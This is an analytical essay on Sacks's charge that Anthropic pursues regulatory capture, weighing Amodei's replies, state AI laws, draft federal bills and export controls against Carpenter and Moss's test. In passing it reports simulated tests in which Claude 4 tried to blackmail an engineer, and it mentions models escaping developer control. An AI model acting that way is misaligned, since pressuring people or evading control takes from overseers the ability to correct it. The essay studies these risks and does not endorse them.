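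Hoffman's endorsement is weak evidence against Sacks's charge. Hoffman had invested in Anthropic, and he was talking about how it releases its products, while Sacks had accused it of lobbying for rules that suit it. Hoffman is also a major Democratic donor, so his support made it easier to present Anthropic as partisan.

In the same exchange, Sacks wrote that the real issue, rather than research, was Anthropic's agenda to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California".

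### What Sacks was claiming

By then Sacks had made four claims that need separate answers: that Anthropic deliberately spreads fear, that it is behind the state AI laws, that those laws damage start-ups, and that the company is partisan or "woke".

Sacks had accepted in May that the risks were legitimate, so his claim about fear concerns Anthropic's motive and how much fear is warranted. Parts of Clark's essay help Sacks's case. Clark urged his audience to tell far more people what worried them, and said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". Anyone who already suspected Anthropic of frightening people into supporting regulation could read this as something like a plan. But Clark said it openly, and the demands he wanted the public to make would fall on companies like his own. People who were anxious about jobs, for example, should "force us to share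 economic data". If the essay was part of a sophisticated strategy, it was also a strange way to treat a White House whose support Anthropic needed for a federal standard, though Sacks could answer that the company was seeking regulation from the states instead.

Sacks gave no evidence in his post that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found little to suggest that the company was single-handedly causing states to adopt AI protections. Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the quarter before. But OpenAI had spent more in 2024 than Anthropic had so far in 2025, and Silicon Valley firms had put over $100 million into political groups to promote AI before the 2026 elections. Anthropic had also opposed a similar California bill in 2024.

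The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that Anthropic was the friendliest of the leading labs to state regulation. It was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, while OpenAI said only after the bill had passed that it could "live with it". OpenAI and Google had also pushed for the moratorium on state laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. This doesn't make Anthropic the cause of state regulation, because state legislators can want AI laws for their own reasons.

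Sacks's post named no start-up that a state law had harmed, but the claim has a reasonable argument behind it. If each state writes its own AI law, a company may have to follow dozens of different rules, and a small one has fewer lawyers to work them out. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reported that the White House had defended the moratorium by pointing to the prospect of 50 sets of rules. But this problem comes from having many laws at once, and would exist even if each were well written. It supports a single federal standard, which Anthropic said it wanted too.

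Sacks had his own interest in start-ups. He and Craft Ventures said they had sold large parts of their AI and cryptocurrency investments. But in July 2025 the firm led or joined a $22 million funding round for Vultron, which makes AI tools for federal contractors, and Vultron's press release mentioned that the White House's AI adviser had co-founded Craft. These connections do not make him wrong about state laws, but they make it awkward for him to accuse others of bending policy to suit a business.

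The charge of partisanship had the most factual support. Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", and Anthropic had hired several people who had worked on AI policy for President Biden. According to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*, Amodei was missing from Trump's September dinner for technology executives. Quartz also cited a Semafor report that Anthropic had refused federal law enforcement requests to use its models for some purposes, including domestic surveillance.

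Most of this shows that Anthropic kept its distance from the Trump administration, and some of it has other explanations. For example, Anthropic bars all its clients from using Claude for domestic surveillance. "Woke" is a vaguer charge, because it could describe the political slant of Claude's answers or the politics of the people who want AI laws. SB 53's rules on safety protocols have no obvious connection with either. Sacks's own defense also weakened the charge, since the White House would hardly have approved Claude for government use if it thought the model was politically dangerous.

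### Amodei's list of agreements

Amodei replied on October 21 with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), which did not name Sacks, Clark or Hoffman. He wrote that there had been "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policy stances" and that some were serious enough to correct.

Amodei began and ended his reply with Vice President JD Vance, who had said that AI was probably both good and bad, and that people should try to get as much of the good and as little of the bad as possible. Amodei wrote that this "perfectly captures our view". Citing Vance was clever because it showed that a senior member of the administration also saw both benefits and dangers in AI. If worrying about AI's harms was doomerism, the charge applied to Vance too. But Vance's remark is compatible with nearly any policy. Sacks could have agreed with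 it and still opposed every law that Anthropic supported, so it is weak evidence of how close the two sides were.

Amodei then listed Anthropic's work for the government. In July the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had awarded the company a two-year, $200 million agreement to prototype AI for national security. Anthropic was also offering Claude to federal agencies for $1. Claude was running on classified networks through partners such as the software company Palantir, and at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

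This is a strong answer to the charge that Anthropic was a "foe" of the administration, because a company opposed to the government would be unlikely to help it with secret military work. The money matters less, since the agreement came to about $100 million a year when Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year by Amodei's figure. However, the arrangement was less secure than the list made it seem. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Trump ordered all federal departments to stop using Anthropic's AI.

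Amodei next wrote that Anthropic had publicly praised the AI Action Plan, the White House's July 2025 national AI strategy, and supported the president's efforts to expand energy supply. He had attended an energy summit with Trump in Pennsylvania, where they had "a good conversation", and other Anthropic executives had joined White House events on health care and education. All of this was on the public record, and Gizmodo noted that the White House had cited Anthropic's praise as a sign of support for the plan. But the praise had not won over Krishnan, who helped write the plan. Amodei also left out the "feudal warlord" remark and the September dinner, which Sacks's followers were likely to remember.

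Amodei wrote that Anthropic, like every major AI company, had hired both Republicans and Democrats, and that its advisory council included former senior Trump officials. He gave no numbers or names, so readers could not judge the balance.

On the main disagreement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic and many other organizations had "respectfully disagreed with a single proposed amendment" to the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's 2025 budget law. He objected that the amendment, a moratorium on state AI laws, would have blocked state action without setting any federal rules, and he pointed out that 99 senators of both parties had voted it down.

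The vote is good evidence that opposing the moratorium was not partisan. But the phrase "a single proposed amendment" makes the dispute sound minor, and the moratorium was the bill's most important provision for AI. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) identified whether Washington should override state laws as the point on which Anthropic and Sacks disagreed. "Respectfully disagreed" is also a mild description of a campaign to persuade members of Congress to vote no.

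Anthropic also disagreed with the administration about export controls. By October the government had relaxed some of the controls that Amodei favored, and he had criticized it for that. Later in his reply he raised the subject, but he mentioned only the Republican senators who agreed with him, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley.

### State law, start-ups and China

Amodei said Anthropic preferred a national standard, which he had proposed months earlier, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. Anthropic had therefore backed California's SB 53, which he called "a carefully designed bill". He did not say how much influence the company had in California or elsewhere, so he did not directly answer the claim that it was "principally responsible".

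Amodei was more specific about start-ups. He wrote that SB 53 exempts any company with annual gross revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had supported the exemption and "proposed an early version of it". Anthropic's revenue was running at 14 times that threshold, so it was asking for a law that would apply to itself. This is the best point in the reply because it is about what the law does, which anyone can check by reading the text.

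Two news reports misstated details that affect the argument. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* described the threshold as one based on profit rather than revenue. A company can have billions in revenue and no profit, so a profit threshold might have exempted Anthropic itself. 404 Media wrote that Anthropic had refused to support the bill until it contained the exemption, but Amodei claimed only that the company had supported the exemption and suggested an early form of it.

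Amodei also argued that Anthropic had no motive to harm start-ups, because they were among its most important customers. He wrote that Anthropic worked with tens of thousands of them and that damaging them "makes no sense for us". This is true of most start-ups, which build products on top of models like Claude. But start-ups that train their own frontier models are competitors, and Anthropic would gain if they found it harder to grow. In Stigler's terms, Amodei's argument covers only the start-ups that are complements to Anthropic's business, while people who worry about regulatory capture worry mainly about those that are substitutes. SB 53's exemption protects small companies of both kinds, at least until they become large.

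Sacks and his allies also objected that state laws would help China. That same week, at a conference in San Francisco, Sacks had called China the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise to beat the United States in AI. Amodei replied that a single state law for the largest companies was not the real danger. He was more worried about American chips filling Chinese data centers, since China could not make such chips itself. He added that Anthropic was the only frontier AI company to restrict sales to companies under Chinese control, and that it had given up significant revenue to do so.

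Refusing customers costs money, so the restriction is better evidence of sincerity than a policy statement would be. But Amodei did not say how much revenue Anthropic had lost, so outsiders cannot tell how large the sacrifice was. His argument about chips also does not settle the argument about state laws. Selling chips to China and having dozens of conflicting state rules could both weaken America's position, and Amodei showed only that he thought the chips mattered more.

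### The evidence on political bias

Amodei devoted a section of the reply to the claim that Anthropic's models were "uniquely politically biased". He cited a January 2025 study from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which he said had found Claude Sonnet 3.5 less biased than the models of most other major providers. He also cited Stanford research from May on how users perceive bias, and wrote that people had rated many other companies' models as more biased. He said Anthropic's own tests of its latest models showed rapid progress toward political neutrality.

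Citing the Manhattan Institute study was shrewd, because Sacks could not easily call a conservative think tank left-wing. As Amodei describes them, the two outside studies support his claim that Claude was not uniquely biased. Claude could still lean left if other companies' models leaned at least as far, and Amodei did not rule that out. Nextgov reported him as saying that Claude's answers had no detectable bias, but he had written that no model from any company is "fully politically balanced in every reply".

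The section probably does not answer Sacks's complaint about "Woke AI", which was about regulation by Democratic states. Surveys of a chatbot's political opinions have little bearing on that. The section was still useful, since the administration was trying to remove "woke" AI from government, and Anthropic, which sold Claude to federal agencies, had reason to reassure them.

### What happened to the warnings

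Amodei said little about the claim that Anthropic spreads fear as a strategy. He wrote that the company believed in "speaking honestly about risks and benefits", that there were risks it would not take even for money, and that it would remain honest because the stakes were so high. He vouched for the company's good faith but gave no reason to think its warnings were true. He did not mention biological weapons, lost jobs or loss of control over AI, the dangers that Sacks had accused the company in May of exaggerating.

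Sacks had already agreed that the risks were legitimate, so Amodei could have argued about the evidence for how large and how near they were. Anthropic had published some of that evidence itself, including simulated tests in which Claude 4 tried to blackmail an engineer. Amodei did not explain why he left this out. He may have thought that discussing catastrophe again would give Sacks another headline to complain about. He may also have been writing for customers and investors who wanted to know whether the government was about to turn against the company.

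Eight days earlier, Clark had written that he was afraid of what his own company was building, and that anyone who believed the creature was not real was "guaranteed to lose". He worried that AI systems might one day want a say in designing their successors. Amodei mentioned the technology mainly as a source of revenue, defense contracts and medical breakthroughs. He hoped to cooperate with officials of any party and make AI a matter of "policy over politics", while Clark wanted the public to put pressure on AI companies.

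Yet Clark and Amodei agree on at least one technical point. Clark wrote that companies were building extremely powerful systems "that we do not fully understand". Amodei wrote that models learn "in ways that are not yet well-understood" and that developers are never fully in control of what the models produce. Clark gave this as a reason for fear, while Amodei used it in the section on political bias to explain why nobody should blame Anthropic for an occasional slanted answer. If developers cannot fully control a model's politics, they have reason to worry about its other behavior, but Amodei did not draw that conclusion.

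Clark had softened his tone before Amodei wrote. After Sacks's attack, he defended transparency rules to Bloomberg by comparing them to the labels on food and medicine, and said that sensible rules now could spare AI the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" applied to nuclear power. An industry that wants to avoid harsh regulation can easily accept this argument without believing that AI is a creature. Anthropic could have justified the same law by appealing to fear, but in October 2025 it quickly turned to ordinary prudence.

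Amodei did not answer the charge about fear, so Sacks could keep making it. In November 2026, after Sacks had left the White House, Amodei published an essay calling for laws to limit the pace of AI development. Sacks responded that "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious".

### How the press read the reply

Reporters mostly treated Amodei's reply as an attempt to repair relations with the White House. Axios described it as damage control but also observed that Anthropic had not given up any of its positions. Both observations are accurate, since Amodei changed his emphasis but did not withdraw his support for SB 53 or export controls, or his objection to the moratorium. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) likewise highlighted Amodei's claims of agreement with the administration. Nolan wrote that Amodei, by quoting Vance, had used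 the vice president's words against the president's own AI adviser.

404 Media was the harshest, saying that Amodei "directly grovels to Trump" and had written mainly to calm investors who were watching a powerful official attack the company. His boast in the second paragraph that Anthropic was the fastest-growing software company in history supports that reading. Anthropic depended on those investors, who would have had good reason to be nervous because it also depended on business customers who might not want a supplier at odds with the government.

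404 Media also thought little of Clark's essay, but it noted that many of the AI industry's fiercest critics would partly agree with Sacks. They too think that frightening talk makes AI companies seem more powerful and valuable, and that established firms use it to shape regulation in their favor. 404 Media found the argument hard to take from Sacks and Musk, who had influenced AI policy by working for the president and publicly bullying competitors. Gizmodo dismissed Sacks's complaint for a similar reason. These objections, like Sacks's remark that Hoffman's support was all people needed to know, are about who is speaking and don't settle whether Anthropic was exaggerating.

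## Do the rules Anthropic has backed fit the charge of regulatory capture?

A charge of regulatory capture is in large part about who would bear the costs of a rule, and outsiders can judge that from the rule's terms without knowing Anthropic's motives. Since 2024 the company has taken positions on state safety laws, a ban on such laws and limits on chip sales, and has written its own proposals for federal regulation.

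### A test for regulatory capture

George Stigler thought the way to discover a regulation's purpose was to see who gained from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider this much too easy, because almost any rule makes somebody better off, so a search for winners nearly always succeeds. The two Harvard professors say that capture happens when an industry, through its own "intent and action", repeatedly steers regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Anyone who alleges it should supply three things:

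- a model of the public interest that other people could show to be wrong
- evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's
- evidence that the industry acted with that intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of the shift

Carpenter and Moss deliberately set a high bar for diagnosing regulatory capture. In one of their examples, an economist noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a federal standard on cotton dust once they had complied with it, and he presumed that the cost of compliance was now keeping out newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing any American law could also explain the firms' silence. They accept that their test will miss some real cases, but they think people far more often see capture where there is none.

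Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. If it is strong, the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or with an entirely new policy and agency. If it is weak, special interests make the regulation worse, but it still does more good than harm. They distinguish anticompetitive capture, in which rules keep out rivals, from "corrosive" capture, in which an industry gets rules that are weaker than the public interest requires. Sacks and Nvidia accuse Anthropic of the anticompetitive kind.

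AI policy specialists tend to worry about corrosive capture. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 of them. Their main fears were that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems lawmakers think about. Interviews can't show that capture has happened, only that specialists suspect it, but agenda-setting is close to what Sacks says Anthropic does with its warnings.

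The conditions for regulatory capture exist. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to the speed of the technology, the concentration of resources in a few firms, and how much more those firms know than regulators do. Lawmakers who realize they lack expertise ask the companies for it. Experts also move between government and the companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic has hired as its first chief global affairs officer, wrote a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book.

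The hardest part of the test is deciding what the public interest is. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that it could be inferred from the statutes Congress has passed, but no such statute exists for AI safety. Sacks judges the proposals by whether they slow down American companies, while Amodei judges them by whether they prevent catastrophes.

### State laws: from SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

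California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, was stricter than the state laws Anthropic later endorsed. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill.

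Anthropic offered conditional support for California's SB 1047, though people sometimes count it among the bill's opponents. In July 2024 it wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it would support the bill if legislators dropped a proposed state agency and focused on penalizing companies whose models caused a catastrophe, rather than policing their precautions beforehand. The legislature made several of the changes it requested. In August Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

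Anthropic's letters count against Sacks's charge, because a company that hoped to control entry through a friendly regulator would not have asked California to drop the regulator. They fit corrosive capture better, since Anthropic asked for a weaker bill and largely got one. However, Anthropic then came close to endorsing the weakened bill, while OpenAI and Google still wanted it to fail.

SB 53, the 2025 law, kept the computing threshold but replaced most of the other duties with disclosure. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the largest developers must publish safety policies and risk analyses, report serious incidents within 15 days, share some internal assessments with the state in confidence, and protect whistleblowers. These are developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue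 above $500 million. Only they can be fined, up to $1 million per violation.

Amodei slightly overstated the exemption in October 2025 when he said the law exempts smaller companies. A small company that trained a model above the computing threshold would be exempt from nearly all the requirements that cost money, but it would still have to publish a basic report on the model and tell the state about serious incidents.

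SB 53 shows little sign of shifting regulation toward Anthropic's interests. Anthropic and its largest competitors already published much of what the law requires, so it did little to raise anyone's costs. It may not have changed Anthropic's behavior much either. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains in his newsletter, thezvi, that the company wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its real safety policy. To him, this suggests that a company can satisfy the law with one document and run itself by another. A law this easy to satisfy does little to keep new competitors out, and it may do little for safety.

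In its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic says it has supported several recent state laws that require developers to publicly describe their safety practices, citing New York's and California's. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its main threshold, $500 million in revenue, is the same as California's, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to oversee them. The legislature first passed a version that barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban after the industry objected, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final law.

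Anthropic opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, although it would have spared the company the cost of complying with SB 53. This is strong evidence that Anthropic doesn't always pick the rule that is cheapest for itself, but it doesn't rebut Sacks's view that Anthropic wants state laws because they cost others more.

There was a respectable argument for the moratorium. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The association's estimate that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 is less useful, since it rests on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. But the moratorium, which OpenAI and Google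 wanted, fits the definition of corrosive capture at least as well as SB 53 fits the definition of anticompetitive capture.

### From disclosure to the power to block a model

In 2026 Anthropic began to ask for much more. Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on transparency laws, export controls and data about jobs because most policymakers would not consider anything stronger, and that these measures "are not enough". His explanation is reasonable, but it supports the claim critics made in 2025 that SB 53 was only a first step.

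The framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. They would have to test their models, publish the results, protect the models from theft and issue a risk report at least every six months. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, each would need an independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect. The government could block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and fines would be tied to a company's global revenue. Anthropic wrote that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework.

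In October, Anthropic's representatives showed lawmakers a draft bill based on the framework. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent and foreseeable danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths and serious injuries. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend one. The bill would override some state laws, including parts of California's.

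Amodei then went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay he published on November 30. It proposes five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes at length:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
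- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release and could also stop training or internal use.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access".
- After a large gain in capability, a company would have to wait before using the new model to improve its successors. Amodei calls this a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement.
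- Legislation would moderate how quickly capabilities advance across the industry.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, adds that the waiting period would be about 60 to 90 days and that regulators could extend it. It explains the fifth principle as safety standards that get stricter as a model's capabilities grow, and says authorities could stop the training or use of a model that falls short. Amodei now wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had complied with every AI regulation.

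### What three companies would have to do

The thresholds matter more than the duties, so it helps to apply them to a start-up with $40 million in annual revenue, a firm with $600 million and a frontier lab.

| Company | SB 53 | June 2026 framework | November 2026 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, $40 million | Nothing, unless it trains a model above 10²⁶ operations. It would then publish a basic report and report incidents. | Nothing, unless it trains a model above 10²⁵ operations and spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. | Nothing, unless its models are at or near the frontier. |
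| Firm, $600 million | Nothing if its models are below 10²⁶ operations. Above that, every duty in the law. | Every duty, if it trains a model above 10²⁵ operations and over $500 million of its revenue comes from AI. | Depends on how close its models are to the frontier. |
| Frontier lab | Published safety policies and risk analyses, incident reports, confidential assessments, whistleblower protection. | Testing, six-monthly risk reports, an independent evaluator, a security program, and the possibility of a blocked release. | All five principles, including outside testing, embedded evaluators and the waiting period. |

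SB 53 imposes no duties on most start-ups, including the thousands that build products on other companies' models. In SB 1047, lawmakers treated 10²⁶ operations and $100 million as roughly the same scale of training, so a company with $40 million in revenue could reach that scale only with a great deal of investors' money. The June framework would cover such a start-up only if it also spent over $1 billion on research, and few people would call a company spending that much small.

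The $600 million firm is the harder case. If it trains a large enough model, it has the same duties as Anthropic, whose revenue was running at more than 100 times that level by August 2026. Both companies can afford to write a safety policy, but hosting evaluators with employee-like access and preparing for government tests would take a much larger share of the smaller firm's budget. The smaller firm is also the one most likely to become a serious competitor. If the principles of November 2026 were to work as a barrier to entry, they would do so for firms of this size.

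Those principles contain no numbers. According to Mynavi News, they target companies whose models are at or close to the frontier, so which companies the rules would cover depends on how lawmakers define "close".

### "A DMV for AI"

Sacks had made his fullest case against approval rules in August 2026, three months before the essay, when he criticized a proposed "FINRA for AI" that he said Amodei and Demis Hassabis were behind. FINRA is the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reproduces his remarks. He said the appearance of self-regulation was a "fig leaf" for a new agency that would report to the government and approve models before release. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses, and said that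 waiting for tests would slow companies down "horribly". He compared the plan to the agencies that approve drugs and aircraft, which he said take years, and concluded that China would win and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

Much of this argument is about delay, which would also hurt Anthropic. The charge of capture further requires that an established lab can earn money from the models it already sells while it waits, whereas a newcomer with no approved model cannot. This is a sound argument, and it applied to Altman's 2023 licensing proposal. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues along similar lines against a central AI regulator, and points out that capture need not involve corruption. It lists lawyers, universities and media companies among the groups whose interests AI threatens, so AI firms would not be the only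 ones with a reason to influence a regulator.

Sacks was wrong, however, to say that this was what Amodei had "always wanted". In 2024 Anthropic asked California to drop plans for a new agency and to rely less on enforcement before any harm had occurred. Its October draft was also very different from a DMV, because a lab could release its model unless the Commerce Department convinced a judge to stop it. Drug companies, by contrast, cannot sell a new drug without the regulator's approval.

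Sacks seemed to recognize the difference. In an October 17 post, he wrote that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He now objected to the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which he said would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported.

The threshold is a reasonable thing to worry about. Anthropic's is one-tenth of the threshold in SB 53 and in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice as many operations as Anthropic's threshold. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, from early 2025, Amodei said the cost of training a model of a given quality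 was falling roughly fourfold a year. As that continues, increasingly capable models will fall below any fixed threshold, and regulators who want to cover them will have to lower it.

The financial conditions in the June framework would prevent most of this, because a company would have to meet one of them as well as the computing threshold. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would reach only the largest developers. If lawmakers kept both kinds of requirement, Sacks's prediction would come true only as start-ups grew into large companies, but he would be right if they kept only the computing threshold.

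### Open models, evaluators and a speed limit

None of these measures bans open-weight models, but developers of those models would find some of the duties very difficult to meet. A developer could not obey an order to suspend a model that was already on thousands of other people's computers. A cautious company might therefore keep its model private, as Anthropic does, and customers would lose a substitute for Claude. Nvidia complained about this effect in 2025. But Amodei has given a safety reason for treating powerful open models differently, and under Carpenter and Moss's test, an effect that helps Anthropic is not evidence that the company intended it.

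The independence of the evaluators is another weak point. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column on a conservative website, claims that the institutions that would do the auditing are all tied to Anthropic, its investors, its founders or the effective altruism movement. The column's phrase "directly controlled" goes far beyond its evidence. But the same donors have funded many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, and an honest evaluator can still share a company's assumptions.

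Anthropic answers that evaluators should have no financial ties to the company and that a system of ratings and assignments should keep labs from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Under the October draft, however, labs could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. A similar arrangement has not always kept financial auditors independent. Assigning evaluators would help more than any rule about fees, because it would remove their reason to please the client, but it would not help if they all came from the same small circle.

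The speed limit might look like the clearest case of a leading company protecting its position. In September, responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. In November, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, said that rules written for labs with "armies of lawyers" would let those labs keep newcomers out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which quotes him, also notes that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, while Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. A law would force Google to accept the kind of delay that Anthropic had chosen.

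Amodei uses the same contrast to defend the law, writing that the "defection" of a single company could endanger the public, however careful the others were. Both interpretations fit the facts, and Yandle's theory explains why. But the waiting period does not obviously favor the leader. It would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so the company furthest ahead would usually have to wait first, and a competitor that was catching up might not have to wait at all. Anthropic also says that Claude writes most of its code, so it would lose the use of its best tool for part of each year.

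Le Pogam also objected that Amodei had written nothing about how to control the officials with power over the models. This is not quite fair, since Amodei asked for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. But he did not explain who would run the agency or how it would resist pressure from the companies or the president, which are the first questions scholars of regulatory capture would ask.

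### The charge that the rules are too weak

Some of the harshest criticism of the October draft came from people who think AI is more dangerous than Amodei does. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi), Mowshowitz wrote that the draft was similar to the FRONTIER Act but overrode more state law and had weaker enforcement. He inferred that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than of the government failing to enforce them against everyone. Mother Jones pointed out in *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) that the government would have no power to act against a model likely to kill only a few people. It also reported that Anthropic had spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

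Anthropic's draft bill fits Carpenter and Moss's test better than anything else the company has backed. Anthropic wrote the text itself and took it to lawmakers, so its action is not in doubt. The draft would have replaced some state laws, including ones the company had supported, and left the government with a narrow power to intervene. Another explanation for that narrowness is that in June the government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and said that limiting the shutdown power might make sense for anyone who did not trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. Requiring the government to convince a judge would protect all developers, including Anthropic, from a hostile president.

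Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a post that thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces. He said the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, and that Anthropic had always thought federal law should override state law only narrowly. He promised to revise the part on state law so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. Six weeks after the draft leaked, Amodei's essay called for a federal minimum that states could exceed. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had also moved toward this position. Trahan had announced on November 19 that their bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

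The draft could not have caused regulatory capture because Congress had not passed it. The episode shows that Anthropic, like most companies that lobby, will ask for terms that suit it and retreat when its allies object. Some people think even the November principles are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Anthropic would lose far more from a ban than from a waiting period.

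Sacks and Mowshowitz can both be partly right about the same bill. A law could impose fixed costs that fall hardest on the smaller firms it covers, and also make it so hard to block a model that it hardly restrains the largest firms. How far each is right depends on the wording of the thresholds and of the power to block, and Anthropic has changed both between proposals.

### Chip controls

Export controls, by contrast, regulate the chip trade and place no duty on Anthropic. They could still be a case of capture, because Carpenter and Moss allow that an interest other than the regulated industry can capture a regulation. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei listed DeepSeek as a possible addition to the handful of companies able to train frontier models and said that "there's a new competitor". The controls benefit Anthropic by making it harder for that competitor to catch up, and they have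 no revenue threshold to exempt small firms.

Besides limits on chips, Amodei asked in November 2026 for controls on semiconductor equipment, a block on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers, stronger protection of model weights and a crackdown on copying models through distillation. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei said he wanted Congress to pass the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Of these requests, the crackdown on distillation most directly serves Anthropic's business, because it would protect Claude from imitation. There is also a safety argument for it, since a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

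Amodei has cited export controls on chips to answer the objection that domestic regulation would let China catch up, saying that the United States could "get the best of both worlds". If the controls work, American labs can slow down with less risk of losing their lead. If chips still reach China, as the smuggling of Nvidia's chips suggests they do, his domestic proposals are more likely to help China catch up, though Anthropic would still benefit from whatever the controls did achieve.

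The policy outcome is the weakest part of the evidence for capture. Anthropic lobbied openly for tighter controls on chips, but in 2025 the government loosened them, as Nvidia had asked. Anyone who applies Carpenter and Moss's test for capture to chip policy therefore has to start with Nvidia, and would still need to show that its lobbying caused the change and that the change harmed the public.

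## How do the essays and speeches join AI's promise to its dangers?

Amodei's October 2025 statement was a short reply to a particular attack, but he and Clark have explained their view of AI's promise and dangers at much greater length in five other texts: an essay Amodei published in October 2024, the talk Clark published in October 2025, and essays by Amodei from January, September and November 2026. They wrote none of the five as a reply to Huang or Sacks. The first essay appeared eight months before Huang criticized Amodei in Paris, and Clark published his talk the day before Sacks attacked it. In the 2026 essays, Amodei writes mostly about faster progress, accidents and the laws he wants, and mentions his critics only in passing. He has used the 2024 essay to defend himself, most angrily in his July 2025 interview with Big Technology, so it is easy to mistake it for a reply to attacks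 that came later.

### The benefit essay of 2024

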